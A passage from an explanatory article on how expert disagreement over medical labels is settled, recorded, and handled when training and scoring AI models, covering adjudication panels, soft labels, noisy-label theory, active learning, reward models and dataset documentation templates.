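- In 20%, the dispute was over image artefacts, such as dust on the lens, which they usually mistook for disease.
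- In 16%, they had confused a microaneurysm with a small haemorrhage, which made the grade too high about as often as too low.

The specialists also sharpened the definitions of the grades. The written scale was unclear, for example, about whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe, and many disagreements disappeared once the three agreed on a more precise rule. They had also used different rules for swelling at the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre as a reason for referral, while the protocol's limit was one. Some of the 12% may therefore reflect the new definitions rather than disease that the majority had overlooked.

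The same three people produced both the first grades and the standard used to score them, so the 88% measures how closely their vote matched their own later opinion. If all three overlooked the same lesion, they had nothing to discuss, and the image counted as correctly graded. No further examination confirmed that they were right about the 25 images. The ophthalmologists took no part in the discussion, so their 84% is a more independent result, but it still measures agreement with three particular specialists.

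The method of settling labels also affected how much a model appeared to improve. An earlier model, given sharper images, had an AUC of 0.978 against the specialists' majority vote and 0.960 against their settled grades. The final model scored 0.986 against both, an improvement of 0.008 by the majority vote and 0.026 by the settled grades. Because discussion takes so much time, Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 of the images they developed the model with, equal in number to 0.22% of the training set. They used these images to choose the model's settings and kept grades that had not been settled by discussion for the rest.

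### Whether another panel would agree

A second panel can show whether discussion produces a repeatable answer or only one group's answer. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. The radiologists first read alone, then each panel discussed its disagreements online in up to two rounds of anonymous written comments. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between one reader from each panel, then between the two panels when their answers were combined in three different ways.

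| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Opaque area of lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

A majority vote was more repeatable than a single reader for every finding. Discussion clearly improved on the vote for fractures and fluid but made little difference for the other findings, though it slightly reduced agreement on nodules. One panel tended to settle on "hedge" for doubtful nodules, and the researchers counted that label as positive.

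Readers disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked the break, and they generally accepted it once a colleague had pointed it out. Counting a scan as positive if any reader reported a fracture worked just as well as discussion and took no extra time. If each of three readers independently has a 40% chance of noticing a faint fracture, at least one will notice it 78% of the time, but at least two will notice it only 35% of the time, so a majority vote misses more of these fractures than a single reader does. The any-reader rule also produces more false alarms. If each reader wrongly reports a fracture on 5% of healthy scans, the any-reader rule does so on 14% and a majority vote on less than 1%.

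Discussion is more useful when a reader has evidence to show the others. On one scan, most of a panel thought the heart was normal, and a majority vote would have kept that label. The dissenting reader convinced the others by measuring the heart's width against the width of the chest.

The panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, but not always in the same direction. On one scan, they reached opposite conclusions about a possible collapsed lung after discussing it. The second panel also remained more willing than the first to report every type of finding except fractures. A panel can therefore reach unanimity while keeping a threshold that another panel would reject. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to show which panel was right.

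### Leaving the decision to a senior expert

Asking one senior expert to settle disagreements is cheaper than convening a panel. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist decided wherever they differed. The haematologist also recorded whether each disagreement was serious enough to change a patient's care, a practice any project could usefully copy. But each disputed answer depended on one person's judgement, which is as prone to bias and lapses as any other expert's.

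England's breast screening programme sends disagreements between its two readers to expert arbitration. In figures for more than 805,000 women reported by Radiology Business, the first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of women for further tests, and the two readers between them wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the programme recalled 4.08%. Arbitration spared about 17,000 women a recall, though the recall rates don't measure how many of them had cancer. More than 8% of the cancers found were detected only by the second reader, so an arbitrator who habitually sided with the first reader would have missed many of them.

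Sometimes the choice of method hardly matters. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared two ways of settling disputes over which cells in a tumour were dividing: a deciding vote by a third pathologist, and a consensus among the original pathologists. The consensus version of the dataset contained 30 more dividing cells, a difference of 0.22%, and models trained and tested on the two versions had almost identical F1 scores (0.790 and 0.791). Similar totals don't prove that the same cells received the same labels, but a team with this result would have little reason to pay for further meetings.

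### Deference and false consensus

People in a discussion may defer to a colleague's rank or confidence instead of the evidence. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) recorded three sleep technologists settling disputes in person about which of five sleep stages to assign to each 30-second stretch of a patient's overnight recording. The discussions sometimes favoured the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert, and a video call had a similar problem.

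The researchers then built a website that hid the experts' identities and backgrounds. Thirty-six experts, in panels of three, labelled 10,349 stretches of sleep and disagreed on 4,543 of them. One at a time, they reviewed the disputed cases, chose a label again and cited at least one rule from the official guidelines to support it. After three rounds, 1,667 cases (37%) were still unresolved. The best predictor of a lasting dispute was whether the experts disagreed about the presence of a particular feature, such as slow brain waves.

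By contrast, three technologists in an earlier face-to-face study reached unanimous agreement on all 30 disputed cases they discussed. In that study, *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had told them they could declare any case irresolvable. The final labels matched one technologist's original answers fairly well (a kappa of 0.63) and another's no better than chance (0.02).

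Social pressure could explain both the unanimity and the one-sided result, but so could better arguments. The face-to-face group also had unlimited time, while each anonymous expert had a single turn to review the disputed cases. Neither study randomly assigned experts to named or anonymous discussion, so comparing them can't show how much deference contributed.

Breast screening records provide a more direct test of how seeing one expert's answer affects another's. De Vries, Staff and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second was more likely to recall her if the decision was visible. Hiding the decision reduced the odds of recall by about 8%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. If the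 second reader agrees because of the first reader's decision, the case never goes to arbitration, because no disagreement is recorded.

A panel that reviews only disputed items won't find mistakes that every expert has made. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (September 2026), Cecil and Freedman looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The first readers were medical professionals, students and AI researchers. GPT-5 then flagged possible errors in 389 passages that none of those readers had marked. When medical experts reviewed all the suspect passages, they confirmed about 90% of those GPT-5 had flagged.

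The experts also found an error in about 71% of the suspect passages that GPT-5 had passed, so they may have been too ready to see errors. When two of them reviewed the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because most of their answers were "error". A team that treats one adjudicator's answer as final would not see this problem.

Later diagnoses are a better test of a panel's accuracy than the panel's own confidence. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the 'single-reader paradigm'* describes meetings in Ireland's breast screening programme at which three to five radiologists discussed cases. Researchers found that the meetings improved accuracy and that in five years the radiologists missed only eight interval cancers (cancers that appear between screenings). Two readers also viewed every scan, so discussion alone does not explain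 the small number of misses.

### The case for keeping every label

Voting, arbitration and discussion all end with one answer. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) argues that the rejected answers can contain useful information, a position it calls perspectivism. Weak perspectivism gathers several opinions and then reduces them to one label, as a vote or a panel discussion does. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels during model training or testing.

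Experts may differ because an item fits more than one category. A dataset that stores only the majority label hides which items those are and presents the majority's view as fact. Basile and colleagues cite earlier work by Plank and others, who took labellers' disagreements into account when training a model to identify parts of speech. They also apply the argument to medicine, citing a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides.

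Basile and colleagues accept that some divergent labels come from error or inattention, and they say that separating these from real differences of view is an unsolved problem. They also acknowledge that hiring more experts is expensive and that it is difficult to score a model without a single correct answer. For yes-or-no questions, they suggest at least 12 labellers, so that a clear majority is unlikely to arise by chance. Three people tossing coins would all agree a quarter of the time, whereas 12 would split 10 to 2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time. Few projects, however, could afford to have 12 radiologists label each scan.

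*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, February 2026), a review of 346 papers from seven conferences, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination" because the largest group of labellers can outvote people with relevant experience. Its clearest evidence comes from a system for judging toxic language that let its operator choose whose judgements to count. Changing the mix of people chosen altered 14% of the decisions about what was toxic. The review's argument is persuasive for toxic language, but not for cases such as a microaneurysm that two of three specialists overlook.

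The practical objection to perspectivism is that a clinic still has to decide whether to refer a patient, and a safety filter still has to block a message or let it through. Munir and her co-authors faced the same constraint when they chose papers for their review. A paper passed the first screening if two of three reviewers agreed, and the team discussed disagreements until it reached a consensus.

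A dataset can keep the experts' separate labels even when a case requires a single decision. Suppose 3 of 10 doctors would refer a patient. A majority vote records "do not refer". A clinic that considers a missed case far worse than a wasted appointment might still want to refer the patient, while one with a long waiting list might not. If the project keeps all ten answers, each clinic can choose how many doctors must favour referral.

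Stored disagreements can also support a third option, asking another expert. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) trained models to predict which patients doctors would disagree about, so that a clinic could send those patients for a second opinion. A project can also train a model on soft labels, which record the share of expert votes for each answer. Storing answers the experts have already given costs almost nothing, so even a project that needs a single label should keep the original answers.

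### Choosing a method for each disagreement

Before anyone discusses an item, the team should save each expert's independent answer. It can then return disputed items to the experts without names attached, and ask each one to mark the evidence for their answer and say what would change their mind. Their replies help identify why they disagreed.

| Cause | A typical reply | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
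| Slip | "I didn't notice that fracture." | A second look, with the evidence marked |
| Unclear definition | "I see the haemorrhages, but I'd call this moderate." | Discussion of the rule, with a named person to decide if it fails |
| Missing information | "I couldn't tell without a CT scan." | Obtain the information, or record the item as undetermined |
| Differing values | "The reply has no disclaimer, but I don't think that matters." | Keep all the labels, and let whoever is responsible for the system choose how to act |

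The team should check for slips first, because they are usually the quickest to resolve. If it can't recheck every disputed item, a majority vote is a reasonable substitute where each expert is more likely to be right than wrong. For findings that most experts overlook, it is better to recheck any item that even one expert marks positive. The team should also review a random sample of unanimous items.

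When experts disagree because a definition is unclear, they should discuss several disputed items together and write down where the boundary between the labels falls. Voting on each item would leave the definition as vague as before. If they can't agree, a senior expert can choose, because two nearby boundaries may be equally defensible and the main thing is that everyone uses the same one. The team then has to relabel every item the new boundary affects, including items the experts originally agreed on.

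Experts can test the new rule by labelling items they have not discussed. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checking plain-language summaries of medical research agreed poorly at first. Clearer instructions helped, but the evaluators still disagreed about how the summaries described the patients and outcomes until they had discussed examples. They then agreed more on 15 documents they had not discussed than on the full set of 75 that two people had rated, though 15 documents is a small test.

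Experts sometimes disagree because they lack information, such as a scan that nobody took or the context missing from some of the HealthBench messages that Borgohain and Mariathas studied. A vote or a senior expert can't supply that information. If the team can't obtain it either, forcing the experts to agree would record a guess as ground truth.

The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies disagreed about what good care requires. Discussion may help such experts understand one another without leading them to agree. If the system needs one rule, the person accountable for it should choose the rule openly and publish how many experts disagreed, because the result of a majority vote would depend on which experts the project happened to recruit.

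Some disputes will have more than one cause, and others will remain unexplained. The team should set a limit on discussion in advance, such as two rounds of comments, and mark any remaining disputes as unresolved. If a model still needs labels for those items, the team can use the majority's answer, provided the record shows that it came from a vote rather than agreement.

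## Training and scoring models on imperfect expert labels

Some labels will be wrong however carefully a team settles them, and the team still has to train and score its models on those labels. Suppose 90% of a project's yes-or-no labels are correct, and a model's score is the share of items on which its answer matches the label.

| Model | How often it is right | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 90% |
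| Errs on 5% of items, independently of the experts | 95% | 86% |
| Copies every label, including the mistakes | 90% | 100% |

When expert labels contain errors, a less accurate model can score higher than a more accurate one. In a two-class test set where 90% of the labels are correct, a model that is always right scores only 90%, because it is marked wrong wherever the label is wrong. A second model, which is right on 95% of items and makes its errors independently of the expert's, scores 86%. It matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of items) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%). A third model that reproduces every label, including the mistakes, scores 100%, even though it is wrong on 10% of items, more than either of the others.

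If the errors are independent and the team knows how accurate its labels are, it can work back from the score:

true accuracy = (score − 0.10) / 0.80

If the model's mistakes are independent of the experts', a score of 86% implies a true accuracy of 95%. Without independence, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 76%, if the model repeats all the experts' mistakes, to 96%, if it repeats none. Independence is a poor assumption for skin images at least, because Cino and colleagues found that dermatologists did much worse on images that neural networks had misclassified. A score above 90% should make the team suspicious, since a model can reach it only by repeating some of the experts' mistakes.

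### When a model "matches" or "beats" experts

Developers often support such claims by scoring a model and some experts against the same labels. On the labels above, a new expert who is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, scores 82%. The model that copies the labels scores 100%, so it appears to beat this expert by 18 points, although both are right 90% of the time.

Comparing a model with experts who helped to make the labels favours the experts. Suppose three experts, each right 90% of the time, label every item independently and the majority decides. Each expert will match the majority on 91% of items, partly because their own vote counts towards it. An equally accurate model with independent errors will match it on 88% and look slightly worse.

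In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) removed this advantage by holding out one dermatologist at a time. They used 78 cases in which people had photographed their own skin and three dermatologists had each listed up to three diagnoses. They allowed the held-out dermatologist and three inexpensive commercial AI models the same number of diagnoses, and scored them against the other two dermatologists. The best model was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given only the photographs.

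| What counted as a match | Held-out dermatologist | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| First diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% |
| Any diagnosis is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| First diagnosis is the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% |

A developer could quote the bottom two rows as evidence that the model matches dermatologists, or the top two as evidence that it falls short. With only 78 cases, gaps of a few points may also be due to chance. The public dataset did not record which dermatologist gave which diagnosis. Dolphin and Knowles could reconstruct this for only 78 of 318 suitable cases, and those 78 tended to be harder. Vocabulary also affected the scores, because about a tenth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's diagnoses matched no condition on the dataset's list and were counted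 as wrong.

The model performed as well as dermatologists on the measures where they seldom agreed with one another. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is likely to happen. It treats an expert's answer as a weighted coin toss. If three of five experts chose the majority label, another expert has about a 60% chance of choosing it too. On 100 such items, that expert has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. A guesser will average 50, so the test can barely separate experts from guessers.

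The researchers checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, comparing AI models with three other radiologists. The table gives their accuracy at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| How the five radiologists voted | Scans | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% |

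The model scored 26 points below the radiologists where the labels were most certain and 5 points below where they were least certain. For enlarged hearts, its overall F1 score was almost the same as the radiologists' (0.66 against 0.68), but on scans with unanimous labels it scored 0.35 against their 0.70. The scores on unanimous scans could easily change with more data, because only about six of those scans showed an enlarged heart. On the same scans, the model was 91% accurate and the radiologists were 98% accurate.

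Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement among labellers, particularly when even experts score below 80%. This is good advice, although unanimous items are probably easy, so a model's results on them may not hold for harder cases.

They also argue that we should expect any classifier, human or machine, to score about 60% on the most disputed items. But a model trained on majority labels can do better. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would say "yes" to a certain kind of scan. A panel of five will then have a "yes" majority 68% of the time. A model that always says "yes" matches the panel on 68% of these scans, while a single radiologist matches it on 54%. The model scores higher because it always gives the most common opinion, and it can do this without detecting anything that radiologists miss.

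The gap between AI and expert accuracy does not always close when experts disagree. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) compared how often an AI system and dermatologists included the reference diagnosis in their top three suggestions. On cases from clinics, the AI trailed by 10 points when a panel was unanimous and was roughly level when all the panel's members disagreed (63% against 62%). On patients' own photographs, the dermatologists were still 11 points ahead when all the members disagreed.

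A model's result can also depend on which experts it is compared with. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports on a study with 652 physicians, in which an AI model did better than the less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists.

### Scores that include the experts' uncertainty

A team can also build the experts' doubt into the score. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) used photographs covering 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had each ranked the possible diagnoses for each photograph. In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels.

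The usual method of combining dermatologists' rankings gives each first choice one point, each second choice half a point and each third choice a third of a point, then treats the diagnosis with the most points as the truth. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), which Stutz and colleagues built on, found that combined rankings were more reproducible than those of individual dermatologists (0.73 against 0.62). But keeping only the top diagnosis discards information about how close the scores were.

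Stutz and colleagues replaced the single answer with a simulation:

1. Decide how far to trust the dermatologists' rankings.
2. For each case, draw a set of probabilities for the possible diagnoses that is plausible given those rankings. The greater the trust, the less the draws vary.
3. Check whether the model's top three suggestions include the most probable diagnosis in that draw.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and report the average accuracy and its spread.

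In the melanoma case, one model suggested haemangioma but not melanoma, and its list included the most probable diagnosis in 70% of the draws. Another model suggested both, and its list included the most probable diagnosis in every draw. At least a quarter of the cases in the dataset had a substantially uncertain first diagnosis. With a medium level of trust, a model's accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Scoring against one fixed answer usually overestimated accuracy. A developer who reports a two-point improvement on such data should show that it holds across the draws.

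The range depends on the level of trust, which the researchers had to choose, and it shrinks to a single number when trust is complete. It also does not account for mistakes that the whole panel shares. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to careless labelling.

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, use a simpler method that needs no simulation. If six of ten experts call an image positive, it counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one in the AUC calculation. The researchers compared four image-recognition models on nine tasks involving skin photographs and chest X-rays, and this weighting often changed which model ranked first. The weighted and unweighted AUCs agreed closely on some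 tasks, with a squared correlation as high as 0.98, but the figure was only 0.47 for detecting a collapsed lung.

Each of those correlations comes from just four models, so the exact values mean little. Soft scores also run lower than ordinary AUCs. Even a model that ranked every image exactly by its share of positive votes would score below 1, because a disputed image counts as partly positive and partly negative wherever it is ranked. Soft scores can therefore help compare models on the same data, but they are not comparable to ordinary AUCs. Lionetti and colleagues found that soft scores gave more stable rankings when they resampled the experts' labels, but they have not tested whether choosing a model this way improves patient care.

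A hospital might instead want to know how often a model will agree with the next doctor it hires. Olayinka (October 2026) tries to predict this in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, using yes-or-no decisions by one AI system and five readers at 1,144 points on breast cancer slides. A statistical model estimates how much readers differ in how readily they say "yes" overall and in how they respond to particular regions and cells. It then simulates new readers with the same amount of variation and calculates how often the AI would agree with them.

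Observed agreement was 55%. The AI said "yes" at 52% of the points, so a reader who answered independently of the AI would agree with it about half the time. Predicted agreement with a future reader ranged from 42% to 65% under different assumptions, which is too wide to help a hospital decide. The study gave a steadier estimate of how much agreement changed when readers could see suggestions from other software. The average change was close to zero, although about 20% of the individual answers switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI.

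Agreement with a future reader is a less ambitious target than accuracy, and a hospital can check it by hiring another reader. But the estimate comes from only five readers and five patients, and it depends on the new reader being similar to the earlier ones.

### Random and consistent errors in training

Training is often more forgiving than scoring, provided the errors are random. Suppose 80% of scans with a certain appearance show a disease, and experts mislabel every scan with a probability of 10%, whatever it shows. The share of these scans with a "yes" label is:

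0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

When the correct label is "yes" and random errors flip fewer than half of the labels, most labels are still "yes", so a model with enough examples learns the right answer. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this property "immunity". With errors of this kind, the best classifier for the faulty labels is also the best one for the correct labels.

The immunity applies to the yes-or-no answer but not to the probability, which falls from 80% to 74% here. The model also needs more data, because the share is now closer to one half and harder to distinguish from it. A 10% error rate requires roughly 1.6 times as many examples, and a 30% error rate roughly six times as many.

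The result also fails if experts make one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose another kind of scan shows cancer 60% of the time, and experts miss 30% of cancers but never raise a false alarm. Only 42% of these scans are labelled "yes", so the model learns to predict "no". A team that knew the miss rate could recover the true rate by dividing by the share of cancers that experts catch (0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60). It might estimate the miss rate from scans labelled by more than one expert or from outside checks.

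Errors tied to particular items are worse still. If radiologists never recognise nodules behind the heart, all such scans are labelled "no", and the training data look exactly as they would if those patients were healthy. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves more generally that when errors can depend on the item, no learning method can guarantee an excess error below a limit proportional to the error rate in the labels, however much data of the same kind it has.

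In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) tested both kinds of error by adding them to the outlines of brain tumours on MRI scans. They trained four kinds of network on the altered outlines and measured how well the networks' own outlines overlapped the correct ones.

| Damage to the training outlines | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Small random distortion | None measurable |
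| Unrealistically large random distortion | 4% to 6% |
| Every outline shifted by 5 pixels | About 10% |
| Every outline shifted by 30 pixels | 27% for one network, about 53% for the others |
| Left half of every tumour missing | 5% to 8% |
| Random part missing, half the tumour on average | None |

Consistent errors did more damage than random ones, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment made random errors less harmful than they usually are. The software distorted each outline afresh every time a network trained on it, so the network received many versions whose average was close to the correct outline. In most real datasets, an expert draws each outline once and the mistake stays fixed. When Vorontsov and Kadoury randomly swapped outlines between scans and left them that way, the result was much worse than if they had deleted the affected scans. Random errors can therefore be harmful,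 especially when a wrong label is unrelated to its item.

Models also reproduce the direction of their labellers' bias. In *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation* (2019), networks trained on outlines that were always too small marked too little tumour, and those trained on outlines that were always too large marked too much. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of outline did less harm. A team that can't remove its labellers' biases may therefore do better with several labellers whose biases differ than with one.

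A team needs some correct labels to remove a consistent error from training data. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) describes correction without any correct labels as almost impossible, but reports that a single carefully outlined image was enough for its method. An outline provides a correct label for every pixel in the image, so a project with one yes-or-no label per scan would need many more checked scans.

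### How a soft label enters the loss function

During training, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy. If q is the probability the model gives to "yes" and y is the label, the loss for one item is:

loss = −y ln(q) − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

Suppose three of five experts say "yes". A majority vote sets y to 1, while a soft label sets it to 0.6.

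| Model's probability of "yes" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.778 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.60 and rises steeply above that. The size of each adjustment depends on q − y, the difference between the prediction and the label, so if the model already predicts 0.60, the soft label produces no further adjustment, while the majority label still pushes the prediction strongly upwards.

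When three of five experts label an item "yes" and two label it "no", the soft-label loss equals the average loss over five copies of the item, one with each expert's label. A team can therefore get the same effect from ordinary training software by listing each expert's label as a separate example with equal weight.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* how majority labels can make a model overconfident. They built an artificial dataset in which opinion on one group of items split 70–30, trained a model on the majority labels, and then corrected its confidence with a standard method, also fitted to majority labels. The correction reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 3.3% to 1.1% when they measured accuracy against the majority labels. But it increased the gap from 6.3% to 9.6% when they measured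 accuracy against individual labels drawn from the split.

Tao and colleagues then corrected model confidence using the spread of labels instead, which shrank the second kind of gap by 55% to 87% on four collections of images and sentences. One randomly chosen label per item worked as well as the full set of votes, because across many similar items the single labels occur in the same proportions as the votes. This may help projects that can afford only one expert per item, if they assign experts at random. But the clinicians' disagreements in the two collections of skin images were simulated, so the same gain has not been shown with real specialists' labels.

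The share of votes from five experts is also an imprecise estimate of the share among all such experts. If three of the five say "yes", the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Training on many similar items averages out some of this uncertainty. Using one expert's stated confidence as a soft label may cost less than collecting five votes, but Stutz and colleagues note that dermatologists' confidence ratings are not comparable from one person to another.

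A model trained on soft labels learns to predict the share of experts who would say "yes", which may differ from the chance that the patient is ill. If only two of five specialists notice a real lesion, the soft label is 0.4, although the correct answer is "yes".

### Choosing what to label when labellers make mistakes

Active learning, which selects the items whose labels should improve the model most, becomes harder when labellers err, because the algorithm must also decide whom to ask and whether to ask again. Proactive learning is one family of methods for making these decisions. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) describes these methods as assuming that each labeller is an expert on some categories and not others. They measure each labeller's accuracy in each category and assign items accordingly. For example, a resident who labels fractures as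 well as a radiologist but misses nodules would receive the likely fractures. However, the algorithm can only guess an item's category before anyone labels it, so a nodule that the model mistakes for a fracture may go to the resident.

Zhang and Chaudhuri studied a project with a cheap labeller who sometimes errs, such as a resident, and an expensive one, such as a physician. The project could train a second model to predict where the two would differ, and ask the physician only about those items, but any errors the second model misses would stay in the training data. Suppose the resident would mislabel 100 of 1,000 scans, and the second model flags 200 scans, including 80 of those 100. The physician corrects the 80, but the other 20 errors remain. They are likely to have something in common, because the second model failed to recognise them, so the main model learns them as a consistent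 error.

Their solution is to make such misses very rare, even if the physician then has to label more scans that the resident would have labelled correctly. To limit the physician's work, they train the second model only on the kinds of items about which the main model is still uncertain. They prove that this method finds the best available classifier if a second model with few misses exists. The method saves the physician time if the resident is often right about the difficult items, but in the worst case it saves none. It also treats the physician's labels as correct, so the main model learns any consistent mistake the physician makes.

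Researchers have usually tested active learning methods on simulated labellers. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (April 2026) used real people. Totakura, Singh and colleagues hired nine or ten online workers per dataset to sort 3,000 news articles, 3,000 consumer complaints and 3,000 film plots into categories, and allowed them to decline to answer. The workers' average accuracy was 74% on the articles, 79% on the complaints and 56% on the plots. The researchers then ran eight active learning methods on the stored answers.

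No method was best on all three datasets. Methods designed for fallible labellers generally beat those that assumed correct answers, and asking several labellers about the same text tended to work better than looking for the single best labeller. One method that looked for the single best labeller was among the best on news articles and the worst on film plots.

The prices in the experiment may have favoured repeated labelling. The researchers ranked workers by accuracy and charged from 1 unit per label for the worst to 10 for the best, so a round's budget of 100 units bought 100 labels from the worst worker or 10 from the best. Real experts' fees may not follow that scale. The workers were also not specialists, and each model started with 500 correctly labelled texts, more than many medical projects have.

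Even with repeated labelling, all ten workers chose a category other than the official one for 89 of the 3,000 news articles. If they had made their mistakes independently, this would almost certainly not have happened even once. Either the workers shared a misreading or the official category was itself doubtful, and paying for more labels would probably not have resolved either problem.

### Reward models as a case of averaged labels

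Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how good a reply is. The chatbot then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If developers average each reply's ratings before training the reward model, a reply that divided the raters can end up with the same score as one that they all rated in the middle, and the reward model has no data to distinguish them.

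Many reward models learn instead from comparisons between two replies, using the same cross-entropy loss. If three of five experts prefer reply A, the loss for a soft label of 0.6 is lowest when the model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. Training on the majority label keeps widening the gap, as it would if all five experts had preferred A.

Consistent labelling errors can do more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier. If raters tend to score long replies too highly, the reward model learns to give longer replies higher scores, and the chatbot trained with it then learns to write longer replies than any the raters saw.

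## Recording who labelled the data and how reliable they were

Anyone who reuses another team's labels depends on what that team recorded. With medical scans, for example, a later user usually can't ask the same radiologists to label the scans again, or find out which instructions they were following at the time. If the dataset holds only the final label for each scan, the user can check some labels against outside evidence, but can't measure how often the radiologists agreed with each other or how consistent each one was.

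### What a later user needs to know

A useful record covers:

- who labelled the items, what qualified them for this task and how the team chose them
- what each label means, and what decision it was meant to inform
- what the labellers saw, including clinical notes, earlier images and any suggestions from a model
- the exact instructions, with every version and the items labelled under it
- how many people labelled each item, and whether they worked alone
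- how far they agreed with one another and with their own earlier labels, with the full counts
- how the team settled disagreements, and how many it left unresolved
- which items, labels and labellers the team removed, and why
- whether the individual labels are available or only the final ones

It is easy to overlook labellers who were removed. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a documentation template for crowdsourced labels, gives the example of an imaginary team that asks people to rate how toxic tweets are. The team picks several tweets that its members consider clearly toxic and rejects any labeller who disagrees. This may be a sensible way to keep out members of hateful online communities, but it also raises agreement among the remaining labellers. Someone who saw only the final agreement figure could mistake it for evidence of how much people in general agree.

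Blank answers can mislead too. Olayinka's study of future readers used NuCLS, a public collection of cell labels on breast cancer slides, which records whether a pathologist failed to report a cell or never labelled that region. Of the 11,440 readings the study could have used, 607 were missing because the pathologist had not labelled the region. If NuCLS had stored both cases as blanks, a later user might have counted all 607 as "no". These gaps were more common when pathologists had software suggestions on screen (9.0% of readings) than when they did not (1.6%), so the mistake would have distorted any comparison between the two conditions.

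NuCLS also records that the pathologists worked without suggestions before seeing them. Olayinka could therefore warn that a change in their answers might be due to practice and not only to the suggestions. Such details are becoming more important because people increasingly check labels a model has produced instead of supplying their own, a shift Munir and colleagues describe in their review.

### How the main templates compare

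*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that every dataset should come with answers to a standard list of questions, from why someone created it to who maintains it. The list is meant for data of any kind and includes little about labellers. One section covers both cleaning and labelling, and in it creators state whether they did either, whether they kept the raw data and whether their software is available. The closest question to "who labelled this?" is about who took part in collecting the data and what they were paid.

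Later templates extend the idea. *Healthsheet* (2022) adapts it to health data. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a checklist for research papers, after two rounds of surveys of 72 physicians, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians.

| Does the template cover… | Datasheets | CrowdWorkSheets | Healthsheet | CLAIM 2024 |
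|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the labellers were | Only as data collectors | Yes, as a group | Yes, including years of experience | Yes, number and qualifications |
| Instructions | No | Yes, word for word | Yes | Yes, with training materials |
| Number of labels per item | No | No | Yes | Not directly |
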